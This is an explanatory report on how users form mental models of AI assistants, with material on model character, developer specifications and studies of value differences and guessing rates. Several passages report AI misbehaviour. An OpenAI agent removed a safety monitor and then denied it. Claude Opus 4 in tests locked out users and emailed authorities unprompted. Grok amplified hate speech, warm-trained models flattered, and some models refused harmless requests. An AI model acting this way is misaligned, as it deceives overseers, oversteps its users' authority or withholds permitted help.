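# Model character and users' mental models of AI: can people predict what a language model will do well, badly or differently?

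## What is a mental model of an AI system, and what is it for?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies build assistants on these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and people use them to draft letters, write software and understand contracts. Anyone who works with an assistant for a few weeks forms an idea of how it behaves, including what it does well, where it is careless and whether it agrees too quickly. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, call this idea a mental model. Users also speak of an assistant's character, meaning the tendencies of style, values and conduct that it shows across many conversations. Mental models matter because a user who is wrong about what an assistant does well will give it the wrong work or check the wrong parts of its output.

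Many users know that AI can be unreliable, often from experience. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), Saffron Huang and colleagues had a version of Claude interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week of December 2025. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7% of interviewees, compared with 22.3% for jobs and the economy and 21.9% for the loss of human autonomy. Interviewees raised 2.3 concerns on average, so those who mentioned unreliability did not necessarily consider it the most important. They were also all active users of one company's product, and Claude sorted their answers into categories. Some 37% said that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and 79% of those had seen it happen.

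### Knowing what a system does and knowing how it works

The concept of a mental model predates AI assistants. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) defines mental models as internal representations that people build from experience and use to understand, explain and predict things, and then to act. The paper's example is a novice who believes that a computer displays whatever she types and remembers it once she presses "save". Her model leaves out nearly everything about how a computer works, but it lets her correctly predict that switching the machine off before saving will lose her work.

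She has a functional mental model: she knows how to use the computer and what it will do. A structural mental model adds how and why it works, such as that the computer holds unsaved text in memory that is erased when the power goes out. Either kind can be good or bad, and the test is much the same for both. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI to its users, a good mental model helps a person interpret a system, predict it, mentally simulate it and know its limits. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies of how people picture AI systems and found some mental models that were neither functional nor structural, but based on an analogy with another thing or a likeness to a person. Someone who thinks of an assistant as a search engine or a junior colleague will draw many predictions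 from that comparison, some of them false.

A mental model that leaves out part of a system's structure can cause serious harm. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who works with a coding agent, an assistant that reads and edits files by itself. Programmers use a file named .gitignore to list files that their version-control software should leave out of the shared record, often including files with passwords. The programmer may assume that the agent can't read those files either. If it can, it may send their contents to an outside company.

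Users may not always benefit from learning more about a system's structure. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use it. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked: a language model continues the text in the editor, and a filter then trims the list of suggestions. The assistant offered five suggestions at a time, and the researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of them. People who had seen the longer video understood the system better and found it easier to use, but they accepted more of the flawed suggestions and their letters contained more errors per word (a moderate difference, d = 0.67).

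Rismani and colleagues suspect overtrust, meaning that people who feel they understand a system rely on it more than they should. That may be so, but the evidence is thin. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, the group with the longer video had fewer native English speakers (42% against 67%), and a pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite. The model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, was also superseded long ago. A simpler explanation is that the longer video taught people how the assistant produced its text but not where the text would be wrong. The software chose at random which suggestions to spoil, so understanding the mechanism could not have helped anyone decide which ones to check.

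### A few facts about language models

Some knowledge of how language models work is useful, and a few paragraphs can cover it. A model is a very large mathematical function, and training sets the numbers inside it. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. It predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write a reply, the software computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

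Picking each token is called sampling. The software usually picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. A different pick early in a reply can change everything after it, which is one reason the same question may get different answers when asked twice.

After pre-training, the model will continue any sort of text, but it is not yet an assistant. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant with chosen behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the model learns at this stage from selected feedback and specialised datasets. Developers have also made large gains by letting systems use more computing power on intermediate steps before the final answer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

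The system prompt is text that the company offering the assistant places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see it. It may set out a role, a tone, today's date or the available tools. The model continues from all the text it is given, so the system prompt shapes a reply just as the user's words do. Two products can therefore run on the same model and behave quite differently.

A user's mental model is of the whole product, and only partly of the language model inside it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) shows how users can misjudge what a product can do. O'Brien and colleagues studied conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a free chat service that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The service could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations. Out of 11,429 conversations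 about Python programming, they found 450 in which a user wrote as if the assistant had an ability it lacked, for instance by pasting in a web address and asking for the data behind it. They concede that some of these users may only have been checking whether the request would work. Many later assistants do have these abilities, which makes the problem worse in one respect, because the same belief can be true of one product or subscription and false of another.

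Unlike most earlier software, one language model can be used for thousands of kinds of task, because its pre-training text contains nearly every kind of writing that people produce and users can put almost any request into words. No menu shows which of these tasks the model does well, and its ability across them is uneven. The *AI Safety Report 2026* from heise online mentions systems that excel in complex settings but fail at counting objects.

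### Delegate, check, or do it oneself

A user with a task can give it to the assistant and use the result without checking it, check the result first, or do the task without help. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same choice, in which users must decide "whether to act, verify, or defer". The purpose of a mental model is to help the user make this decision well.

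The simplest formal version leaves out checking. It comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, who studied people who receive advice from an AI system and either accept it or override it. For each input *x* the system gives an output *h(x)*, which is right or wrong. The error boundary is the function that records which:

*f* : (*x*, *h(x)*) → {true, false}

In plain words, it is the line between the inputs that the system handles correctly and those that it gets wrong. The user cannot see this line and has to work from a guess at it. In the simplest case the guess is also a function, one that marks each input "trust" or "do not trust":

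*m* : *x′* → {trust, do not trust}

The prime on *x′* shows that the person and the machine may have different information. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips her pills, while the machine works from hospital records that do not show it.

The user loses something wherever *m* and *f* disagree. Bansal and colleagues assigned monetary values to these losses in a game where paid online workers sorted objects with help from a fallible AI adviser. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a button to get the right answer without the adviser, but then they earned nothing. The table applies these amounts to a hypothetical user with ten office tasks, eight of which the assistant would get right.

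| Task | Assistant's result | User's map | Payoff (cents) | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a meeting | right | trust | +4 | |
| Translate an email | right | trust | +4 | |
| Draft a polite refusal | right | trust | +4 | |
| Reformat a list of addresses | right | trust | +4 | |
| Explain a clause in a lease | right | do not trust | 0 | under-trust |
| Find the page of a quotation | wrong | do not trust | 0 | |
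| Add up expenses | right | do not trust | 0 | under-trust |
| Write a spreadsheet formula | right | trust | +4 | |
| Give a museum's holiday hours | wrong | trust | −16 | over-trust |
| Proofread a cover letter | right | trust | +4 | |

The user ends with 8 cents, 24 fewer than a user with a perfect mental model would have earned. One case of over-trust lost 16 cents, and two cases of under-trust lost the other 8. Over-trust is the worse mistake with these payoffs, but the user can at least notice it in some cases, such as when they turn up at a closed museum. Under-trust goes unnoticed because a user who adds up the expenses by hand and gets them right never learns that the assistant would have got them right too.

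Someone who handed over all ten tasks would earn 32 cents and lose 32, ending with nothing, the same as someone who handed over none. In this setup, an assistant that is right 80% of the time doesn't help a user who can't tell which tasks it will get wrong.

Both mistakes can come from drawing the boundary in slightly the wrong place. In one round of the game, the AI adviser failed on small circles. A player who stopped trusting it on all small shapes would reject good advice. One worker learned to override it only on small red circles and kept losing money on the small blue ones.

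An assistant that samples its answers may succeed at a task today and fail at the same task tomorrow, so a yes-or-no map is too coarse. Bansal and colleagues allow for a mental model that gives each input a probability of success, *p*. At the prices above, accepting a result unchecked beats doing the work oneself when 4*p* is greater than 16(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 0.8. This threshold depends on the stakes, and would drop to 0.5 if a mistake cost only 4 cents.

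The same calculation can include checking. Suppose that a check costs 1 cent and catches every error, and that the user does the task by hand whenever the check finds one. Checking is then the best of the three options for any *p* between 0.25 and about 0.94. If the check misses half the errors, checking is best only between 0.75 and 0.875, and below that range the user does better to work alone. Checking everything is therefore good advice only where checks are cheap and reliable, and the cover letters in the experiment by Rismani and colleagues suggest that people's checks are often neither. One of Anthropic's American interviewees complained of a permanent "fact-check tax".

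### What a predictable collaborator would have to offer

People who call an assistant a collaborator usually expect to get to know it as they would a colleague, and to hand over work based on what they learn. This only works if the assistant is stable and predictable in three respects.

Users can learn where an assistant fails only if it behaves the same way when a task is repeated. Suppose two assistants each get 80% of the ten tasks right. One always fails on the quotation and the museum, while the other fails on any task one time in five, at random. With the first, a user can learn the two weak spots and earn the full 32 cents. With the second, every task has an expected value of zero, and experience doesn't help. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about AI agents, and therefore treat consistency and predictability as separate measures from accuracy.

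The assistant's behavior on new tasks would also have to be predictable from its behavior on old ones. A doctor using a program that predicts readmissions asks it the same kind of question every day, but the user of a language model may bring a lease on Monday, a spreadsheet on Tuesday and a eulogy on Wednesday. Most of what she will ever ask is something she has not yet tried, so her mental model has to extend beyond the tasks she based it on. The assistant doesn't have to be equally good at everything, but its successes and failures have to follow a pattern that a person can learn and apply to new tasks.

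The conduct would also have to persist through a long conversation and over months, as the company replaces one version of the model with another. An update can do harm even if it raises overall accuracy. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a program on elderly patients, and then gets a new version that is more accurate overall but fails on those patients.

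This report uses these three requirements to assess the evidence that follows. An assistant can meet them and still perform badly, just as a clerk who always gets dates wrong is predictable. Meeting one requirement also doesn't guarantee meeting the others. If a company froze a model at one version and turned off random sampling, the same prompt would produce the same answer every time, but a user who changed a few words of the prompt might still have no idea what answer to expect.

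## What do people mean by a model's character?

Someone who calls an assistant "careful" may mean that it writes in measured sentences, turns down risky requests, asks before deleting a file, or rarely makes arithmetic mistakes. People use "personality" for all four: writing style, the values behind judgement calls, habits and abilities. A user who treats them as one thing will make bad predictions, because an assistant can be good in one respect and poor in another.

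### Four things that go under "personality"

Manner of writing covers tone, length, warmth, humour and the use of emoji. Users notice it first, and companies can change it most easily. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant, then a ChatGPT model, more conversational by editing its system prompt, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Users could also set its warmth in a menu. Neither change involves retraining.

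A model can have a disagreeable manner and still behave well. Simon Willison, in *31 posts tagged “ai-personality”*, quotes text that Google's Gemini wrote in December 2025 while reviewing another model's comments on its code. Gemini began with a jealous-sounding complaint ("Oh, so we're seeing other people now?") and then accepted one of the criticisms as "a solid catch".

A model's values show in its judgement calls, such as whether to join in when a user is being cruel about someone. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began posting offensive replies on the social network X. According to an explanation later posted by Grok's account, which Willison also quotes, the cause was a few lines in its instructions. These included instructions to reply "just like a human", keep the post engaging and reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The lines were mostly about manner, but they led Grok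 to reinforce whatever leanings a user had shown, including hate speech. A chatbot can sound chatty and engaging whether or not it joins in, so users could not have predicted the replies from Grok's voice alone.

Conduct is how the assistant behaves during a task, including whether it asks questions, hedges, flatters or goes beyond the request. People can share a model's values and still dislike its conduct, as tests of Claude Opus 4 show. Anthropic, which released the model in May 2025 and has since replaced it several times, gave it control of a computer, told it to "take initiative" and placed it in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong. Willison reports that it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and the police. Most people share the objection to wrongdoing, but few want an assistant to take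 steps like these without asking.

A model's profile of abilities is the pattern of tasks it gets right and wrong, and a pleasant manner is weak evidence of it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to write more warmly gave more wrong answers. The increase was larger when the user had stated a belief along with the question. The models are now old, and the study compared versions of the same model, so it doesn't show that the curtest product on the market is the most accurate.

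### A trait as a summary and as a cause

People can read a trait word such as "flattering" in two ways. One is as a summary of what a model did in some set of past conversations. Anthropic has published figures of this kind for conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found flattery in 9% of all these conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to the passage Willison quotes.

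"Claude seldom flatters" is a fair summary of the whole set, but it is true only if the classifier is accurate and the conversations are typical. Even then, it is mainly useful for predicting behavior across a similar mix of conversations. A user who brings only relationship problems should expect flattery about one time in four, nearly three times the overall rate.

When people use the word to name a cause, they mean something that training put in the model, which produces the behaviour and would keep producing it in situations nobody has tried. People rely on this meaning when they see an assistant flatter someone about a marriage and then distrust its praise for a business plan. This meaning requires much more to be true. The same disposition would have to be at work in both conversations and be strong enough to matter whatever else the prompt contained. We would also expect the two behaviours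 to change together, so training that reduced flattery about marriages would reduce it about business plans too. The uneven rates for Claude don't rule out a common cause, since a steady tendency to give way would show more often on subjects where users argue harder. But they do mean that the trait alone isn't enough to predict the behaviour, because the subject also matters.

Developers often describe traits as causes of behaviour. In *Claude's Character* (2024), Anthropic writes that traits and dispositions "determine how models react to new and difficult situations". But it later explains that it doesn't want Claude to treat its traits as rules without exceptions, and that training only nudges Claude's general behaviour towards them. Traits that are causes in this weaker sense change how often a behaviour occurs, but users still can't be sure what the model will do in any single case.

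Askell and Carlsmith make a stronger claim in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the character it wants Claude to have. They believe that training Claude in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of what Claude is. For example, they say that a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, might generalise from that rule and become the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs. If this is right, trait words can sometimes name real causes of a model's behaviour, perhaps because post-training selects one persona from the many that a model can enact. But Askell and Carlsmith offer the example as a risk and describe the general claim as their present understanding, so the claim is not yet a reason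 to trust any particular inference from one task to another.

### How Anthropic sets Claude's character

Anthropic first added what it calls character training to the post-training of Claude 3, and described the method in June 2024. Researchers began by writing a list of traits in the first person. One of them was "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". The rest of the procedure used text that Claude generated itself:

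1. Claude wrote a variety of messages that a person might send and that bore on a trait, such as questions about values or about Claude.
2. With the list of traits in view, Claude wrote several different replies to each message.
3. Claude ranked its replies by how well they fitted the character.
4. Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model, a second model that learns which replies rank higher, and used this to teach Claude the traits.

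People did not rate the replies, but researchers checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour and adjusted the list by hand. The ranking in the third step rewards a reply for being in character, not for being correct, so there is no reason to expect this training to make a model better at arithmetic. Many people found Claude 3 more engaging to talk to, but Anthropic regarded an excessive desire to be engaging as a bad trait. The company left open whether models should have one coherent character or be easier for users to customise.

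The constitution largely favors the idea of a single character. It is over 35,000 tokens long and written mainly for Claude to read, and Anthropic uses it in training. An earlier version had a clear effect on one model, Claude Opus 4.5. In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got that model to reproduce a 14,000-token text about its values that was not in its system prompt. He repeated the request ten times and got almost exactly the same text, and Askell then confirmed that Anthropic had trained the model on a real document of this kind, as Willison recounts.

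Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's character and values to stay "fundamentally stable" across creative writing, philosophy, technical work and difficult emotional conversations, though its tone may become more playful in casual talk and more precise in technical discussion. They also want its character and values to hold when a user tries to change them through role-play or persistent pressure. One of their reasons is that a stable identity makes behaviour predictable. But they expect training to fall short in places. The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, so the company's specialised models may not fully fit it.

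### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, first published in 2024. Its central "chain of command" ranks instructions from OpenAI, product developers and users to settle which applies when they conflict. Hard rules hold whatever a developer or user wants. Everything else is a default, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes some defaults as easier to change than others. The model may adjust its tone and style to hints in the conversation, but its truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit request, because OpenAI doesn't want them to "quietly drift based on vibes".

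A model may give a breezy reply to a person who writes in slang. If the same person seems to favour one political party, the model should still answer a factual question objectively, unless the person asks for a one-sided case.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept objectivity as a strong default but removed most of the detailed guidance on style, and the model's style is now meant to adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An earlier version described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

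The new version also covers what a model should do with memories of earlier conversations. Cornelißen (2026) describes several of the principles in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. A request made in one situation does not count as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and a preference the model has inferred never overrides an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. Users should not have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

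So both companies want their models' values to stay constant while tone adapts to the user. If they succeed, tone will be poor evidence of what else a model is like, because it will partly reflect how the user writes.

But they disagree on where tone ends. The revision treated passages on curiosity and loving humanity as style guidance, and dropped or played them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that these were never matters of style. Anthropic had listed curiosity among the traits it trained into Claude 3. So a user who values an assistant's curiosity might find that one company treats it as part of the character and the other as a preference that can vary from user to user.

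### Fixed rules or trained judgement

Developers can train a model to follow set rules, or they can try to give it good values and let it judge each case. Published rules let users know in advance what the model should do, while a model that uses judgement can deal with cases that no rule covers.

OpenAI argues for writing detailed guidance for its models. Specific guidance leaves fewer separate judgement calls, so answers to similar prompts vary less. If the guidance is public, users can also tell whether a surprising answer is a fault or the intended behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect smarter models to make the guidance unnecessary, because people disagree about values and reasoning alone can't settle those disagreements. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide everything else and people would have nothing definite to debate.

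Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, puts most weight on this last point in *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), which gives a personal view. People can argue about a rule, decide on it and record the change, and then everyone follows it, including those who disagreed. Barak also values good character in a model, but wants models to use their moral intuitions to interpret human rules, as judges do, rather than make up their own rules. Suzanne Nossel, a member of the Oversight Board, is blunter in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, calling Anthropic's document a constitution about "vibes, not rights".

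Anthropic gave up its earlier list of standalone principles because, according to its announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, models need to understand the reasons for what developers ask of them if they are to judge well in new situations. Askell and Carlsmith grant that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to get around. They object that rules don't anticipate every situation and do harm when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their purpose. They therefore prefer judgement, but keep a few absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would do great harm, such as helping with a biological weapons attack. They accept that relying on judgement comes "at some expense of predictability".

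Suppose a user wants help with a letter to her estranged brother. If the model follows the rule about recommending professional help, she knows to expect the recommendation and can skip it. A model that uses its judgement may leave it out and write her a better letter, but she can't be sure in advance, and a slightly different request might change the result. She can still make a reasonable guess by asking what a sensible person would do. That works as long as the model's idea of good sense is close to hers, and it is likely to work worst in the borderline cases where she most needs to know what the model will do.

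Rules make a model predictable only to users who know them, and even those users have to guess when the rules conflict or don't cover a situation. OpenAI accepts that rules can't capture everything, and its October revision of the Model Spec gives judgement a larger role. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The revised Spec also limits that judgement. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model may help a user reconsider an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made.

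The two approaches may differ less in practice than on paper. Mowshowitz thinks that the October revision, which still consists of rules of action, moved the Spec further from Anthropic's emphasis on character. But when Barak tried the same prompts on ChatGPT and Claude for a lecture, the answers were more alike than different. One exception was that ChatGPT was willing to roast a short, balding computer science professor, which the Spec allows when a user asks. The trial was too informal to measure how the models differ. Barak suspects that the contrast lies partly in what each company chooses to publish.

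Users can't tell from either kind of document what a model will do. OpenAI says its models fall short of the Spec because training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident and can't cover every situation. It adds that a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to mistakes elsewhere. In October 2026, a week before the new version appeared, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Lying is against the Spec, so a user who relied on the text would have expected the agent to admit it.

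## How much do models differ from one another?

People who use several assistants often describe their personalities, calling one warm and another cautious. Such descriptions help predict a model's next reply only if the differences between models are large compared with how much each model varies between conversations. Three Claude models in use in May 2026 differed only slightly in the values they expressed. Models differ far more in some narrower behaviours, such as whether they guess when they don't know a fact.

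### Counting values in real conversations

To compare models' values, researchers need a list of values to look for. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, built one from 700,000 conversations with Claude, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from one week of February 2025. They kept the 308,210 conversations in which the replies relied more on judgement than on facts, and had Claude name the values each conversation showed.

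They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or worthwhile that seemed to influence a reply. For example, when a user complains that her job doesn't suit her, an assistant that suggests reshaping the role expresses "personal agency", while one that suggests using the job to build new skills expresses "professional growth". These labels describe what the model wrote, not what goes on inside it.

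The list contained 3,307 values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and professionalism in 22.9%, but three quarters of the values appeared in fewer than one conversation in 2,500. The values Claude expressed depended largely on the task, with "healthy boundaries" coming up unusually often in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events. They also depended on the user's own values. When a user expressed "authenticity", for example, Claude often did too.

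It is hard to compare models fairly when people bring different topics to each one. If people took their relationship troubles to one model and their business plans to another, the two would seem to hold different values even if they would answer any given message identically.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, tries to solve this problem. It covers 309,815 conversations on subjective tasks, drawn equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and from the 20 languages that people use most on Claude's website. It also controls statistically for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.

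They merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones, and Claude marked each of these as present or absent in every conversation. They then looked for values that tend to occur together and combined them into a few scales, or axes. For example, replies that Claude labelled "warm" often also got the label "encouraging", and less often "rigorous" or "accurate", so warmth and rigour became the two ends of one axis. There were four axes in all:

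- Deference or caution: going along with what the user wants, or guarding against risk and harm.
- Warmth or rigour: showing positivity and care, or stressing accuracy and precision.
- Depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candour or execution: being open about uncertainty, or producing a polished and confident answer.

Not all of these pairs are true opposites. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that warmer replies tended to be less rigorous, but depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation.

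Together the four axes capture 15% of the variation that remains after the controls, far more than the little over 1% they would capture if the 339 values were unrelated and equally variable. But most of the variation between conversations is still left out, so someone who knew exactly where a reply would fall on all four axes would still know little about which of the 339 values it would express.

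### The three models' profiles

Anthropic reports each model's average position in standard deviations, which measure how widely conversations spread around the overall average. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about two thirds of conversations lie within one standard deviation of that average.

No model's average was more than about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle. Opus 4.7 stood out most, at 0.24 towards caution and 0.23 towards depth. It was more likely than the others to warn of risks unprompted, challenge users' assumptions and criticise their work frankly. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 towards warmth and 0.14 towards both deference and brevity, and was more likely to joke, comfort users and praise their ideas. Opus 4.6 was closer to the middle, at 0.10 towards rigour, 0.09 towards deference and 0.08 towards brevity. It tended to get straight to the point and do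 no more than the user had asked.

These profiles match what people had already said about the models. Users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, Anthropic's staff associated Opus 4.6 with brevity, and the company had called Sonnet 4.6 warm at launch. Anthropic takes the match as a sign that the method measures something real.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. As The Decoder notes, some of these descriptions came from Anthropic, and Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models compared, produced the labels. Anthropic did review the labels by hand. The users' comments are stronger evidence because users had no part in the labelling, though some may have read the company's descriptions first.

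### From an average to a single conversation

If the profiles are accurate, how often will a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation?

The averages lie on opposite sides of the overall mean, so the distance between them is 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38 standard deviations. If the scores for each model are roughly normal and spread by about one standard deviation, then the difference between two random conversations has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The chance that this difference is above zero is

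*P*(Opus more cautious) = Φ(0.38 / 1.41) ≈ Φ(0.27) ≈ 0.61

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*.

Someone who guessed from the models' reputations that the Opus conversation was the more cautious one would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. Differences between the three models account for only about 3% of the variation along this axis.

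The same reputation becomes reliable over many conversations, because random variation between them averages out. The average of ten random Opus conversations would be more cautious than the average of ten random Sonnet conversations about 80% of the time. With a hundred of each, that would rise to more than 99%. A model's reputation combines the experience of many users, so it can be accurate about a difference that any one of them would struggle to notice.

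Extreme cases may also contribute to a model's reputation. Under the same assumptions, about 3.9% of Opus 4.7 conversations would lie more than two standard deviations towards caution, compared with 1.6% for Sonnet 4.6. If users mostly remember exasperatingly cautious conversations, they would remember more than twice as many from Opus, even though typical conversations with the two models are much alike.

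The 61% figure compares two different conversations, which may differ in ways that the controls miss. The reputation might be a better guide for a user who sent the same message to both models, because that would remove some of those differences. The study didn't compare replies to the same message, so it can't show how much better.

### The same model in another language

The values Claude expressed also varied with the language of the conversation. Anthropic found the largest shifts on two axes, warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more polite phrasing, humour and praise for the user's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It leaned towards candour in Dutch and execution in Indonesian. It was also most deferential in Arabic and most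 cautious in English.

Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good the plan is. Anthropic wants Claude to adapt its tone, but these differences go beyond tone, because whether the assistant asks for evidence can change what the user does next. A Hindi speaker who relies on English-language reviews of Claude may therefore expect more criticism than she gets.

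Anthropic doesn't yet know why the shifts occur or how many are desirable. It has more training data in some languages than in others, so its training may produce the intended character less consistently where data is scarce. Claude may also be following the ordinary manners of each language. The labelling itself may vary too. For example, Sonnet 4.6 might label a courteous phrase as warm more readily in one language than in another. Anthropic tested for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule it out, according to The Decoder.

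### Twelve models facing the same dilemmas

Three models from one company may be unusually alike, and everyday requests may give them little reason to differ. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) compared twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Newer models have since replaced all twelve. The researchers used the list of values from *Values in the Wild* to generate more than 300,000 requests, which all twelve models answered. Each request involved two values that a model could hardly satisfy together.

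One request was about whether an internet company should charge low-income rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4's answer strongly supported the lower price as fairer, while the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 emphasised profit. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it).

At least two of the twelve models differed meaningfully in more than 220,000 cases. This is a low bar, since only one of the 66 possible pairs had to differ. Stronger evidence of disagreement comes from the roughly 70,000 cases, nearly a quarter of the total, in which some models favoured a value that others opposed. Even this proportion is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers designed the requests to be hard. It does show that models that handle ordinary requests in much the same way can respond differently to a dilemma.

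Knowing which company made a model helped predict some of its choices. In the cases with the most disagreement, Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility than the others did, and OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok more often stressed emotional depth. But business effectiveness, personal growth and social equity showed no clear pattern by company.

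Refusals also differed. Claude models declined potentially problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models, though they usually explained why and suggested an alternative. OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to refuse without elaboration. Grok 4 most often gave answers that differed sharply from those of nearly all the other models, partly because it accepted requests that they treated as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second because it sometimes refused harmless requests. All twelve models refused more often than usual when requests involved a risk of child grooming.

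Some of these differences may come from gaps in the developers' rules. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec and found that all five broke it together 5 to 13 times as often in cases with high disagreement. In many of those cases, two of the Spec's principles conflicted, such as assuming that a user means well and withholding risky information. The models seemed to settle such conflicts arbitrarily, so a user who knew both the Spec and a model's usual manner might still mispredict its response.

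The study's materials are biased towards Anthropic's models, because the list of values came from conversations with Claude and Claude models did most of the scoring. The price example is clear without scoring, but the exact counts depend on Claude's judgement.

How much models differ also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. For the *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and had a language model judge the results. The gap between the best and worst models was 15.9 percentage points for showing desirable behaviour, such as supporting a user's learning, and 38.6 points for avoiding harmful behaviour. The models' ranking changed with the simulated user's age and with the weight given to each measure.

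### Guessing, where the differences are large

A model that doesn't know a fact can admit it or make something up. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of which one models do, made for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the firm released version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

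The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It measures how often the model guessed wrongly on those questions when it should have admitted that it didn't know, not the share of all its answers that are false.

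According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% in late October, its Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had 50%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in November.

Suppose that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra each face a question they can't answer, and that whether one guesses doesn't depend on whether the other does. There is about a 57% chance that Astra guesses and Argon doesn't, and under a 2% chance of the reverse. When only one of them guesses, a user who knew only their reputations for guessing would rarely be wrong about which one it was.

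A low rate doesn't mean a model knows more. The table shows results for 100 questions from the test. Some of the figures are calculated from the firm's published net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate | Share of right answers among right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 96% |
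| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 93% |
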